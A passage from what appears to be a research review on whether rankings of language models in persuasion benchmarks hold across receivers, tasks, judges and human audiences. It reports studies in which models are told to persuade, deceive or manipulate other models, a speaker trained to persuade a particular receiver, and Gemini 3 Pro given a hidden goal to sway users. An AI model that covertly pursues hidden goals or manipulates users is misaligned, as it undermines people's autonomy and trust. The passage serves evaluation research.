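Persuasion scores appear to transfer better to another receiver than to another task, at least for rational persuasion. Dementaviciute and colleagues repeated two tests on twenty items, replacing GPT-4.1-mini with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the receiver. The new rankings correlated with the originals at 0.77 for Subjective Opinion and 0.83 for Benign Request. When they reran part of each test with the original receiver, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.72, so changing the receiver altered the rankings little more than random variation between runs did.

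The Benign Request result is weaker evidence about receivers than it seems, because a judge rates the speaker's attempt, not the receiver's decision. The receiver affects the rating only through its effect on the conversation. The researchers also didn't try a second receiver on any of the manipulation tests. The speakers might rank quite differently with a receiver that recognises a con than with one that doesn't.

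Results from Reduce Meat suggest that a persuasion score from one task may not predict the score on another. The receiver played two characters, one easy to persuade and one hard, and the speakers' rankings against the two correlated at −0.30. Random halves of the test, each containing both characters, would correlate at about 0.70, so noise probably doesn't explain the negative correlation. The combined score's reliability of 0.82 does not show this disagreement. The same underlying model played both characters, so changing only the receiver's instructions may be enough to reorder the speakers.

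Smith and colleagues had two agents negotiate the time of a meeting. An instruction to persuade raised the share of runs in which the speaker got its preferred time from 2.7% to 36.3%, but 34.9% of runs ended without agreement. Most of these failures occurred when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the receiver, because it offered compromises that the speaker rejected. With that receiver, the instruction lowered the speaker's average result in five of six pairings, whereas with the other two receivers it raised the result in seven of twelve. A speaker that refuses to compromise will do well against a receiver that gives in but badly against one that bargains. Smith and colleagues also found no clear ranking of persuaders across the situations they tested.

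*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) tested a speaker trained to persuade only Qwen3-14B. The share of receivers that accepted its proposals was 52% for Qwen3-14B, 75% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Against all three, it did better than untrained speakers that had only been prompted to persuade. Its advantage therefore carried over to receivers it hadn't been trained against, even though it could have learned weaknesses particular to Qwen3-14B. Its success rate still varied between receivers. GPT-5.6 Luna may simply be more susceptible to persuasion, so the 75% doesn't mean that the speaker was especially well suited to it.

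When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced GPT-4o as the judge in the tests by Dementaviciute and colleagues, the rankings barely changed for Rationale (a correlation of 0.97) and MakeMeSay (0.99), but they changed more for Benign Request (0.73). This is probably because a judge in MakeMeSay only has to decide whether the receiver identified the codeword, while a judge in Benign Request has to rate how effective an attempt was on a five-point scale. Scores that depend on a broad impression, like those in Benign Request, therefore need more than one judge.

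It is harder to say whether any of these rankings would hold with people. Dementaviciute and colleagues could compare their judge, GPT-4o, with human verdicts only on the Rationale test, where it agreed with 77% of 211 verdicts. That supports using GPT-4o to judge written arguments, but it doesn't show that GPT-4.1-mini is persuaded by the same speakers as a person would be.

Results with people also vary considerably between settings. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared language models with human persuaders. It found no difference in persuasiveness on average, but chance could not explain about 76% of the variation between results. The model, the conversation format and the topic together accounted for most of the differences between studies. However, there were only twelve results,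 so a combination of several factors could fit them well by chance, and no single factor was statistically significant. Akbulut and colleagues also found that one model's results differed between topics and between countries.

### Influence without instructions

In all nine tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues compared, the model is told to persuade, deceive or write persuasively. In ordinary discussion, a model usually just gives its answer and reasons, so its influence there might depend on different habits.

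*Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) compared the two situations by simulating 6,000 conversations between users and five models. The researchers told the models to be as persuasive as possible in some conversations and gave them minimal instructions in others. Even with minimal instructions, all but three of 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasive technique. The list of techniques includes logical argument, which almost any useful answer contains, so this figure is less alarming than it sounds.

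When models were told to persuade, they used framing, which presents information in a way that favours one conclusion, more often by 18 percentage points. Encouraging the user to reflect fell by about the same amount, to 4% of replies. A test that tells models to persuade therefore measures more one-sided writing than users normally see. Poungpeth and colleagues counted techniques, not changes of mind, so their study can't show whether the models that persuade best when instructed are also the most influential without the instruction.

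In some conversations, Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal without telling it to use manipulative tactics. This is somewhat closer to an agent that merely reports its answer, but a model with a hidden goal is still trying to influence the user.

A direct test would rank the same models twice, once when told to persuade and once in free discussion without that instruction. The discussions would need controls without a peer and separate counts for right and wrong answers, or the second ranking would partly reflect accuracy. Fifteen models would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.7 between the two rankings. The same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25, the average that Dementaviciute and colleagues found between their tests, would require about 120 models.
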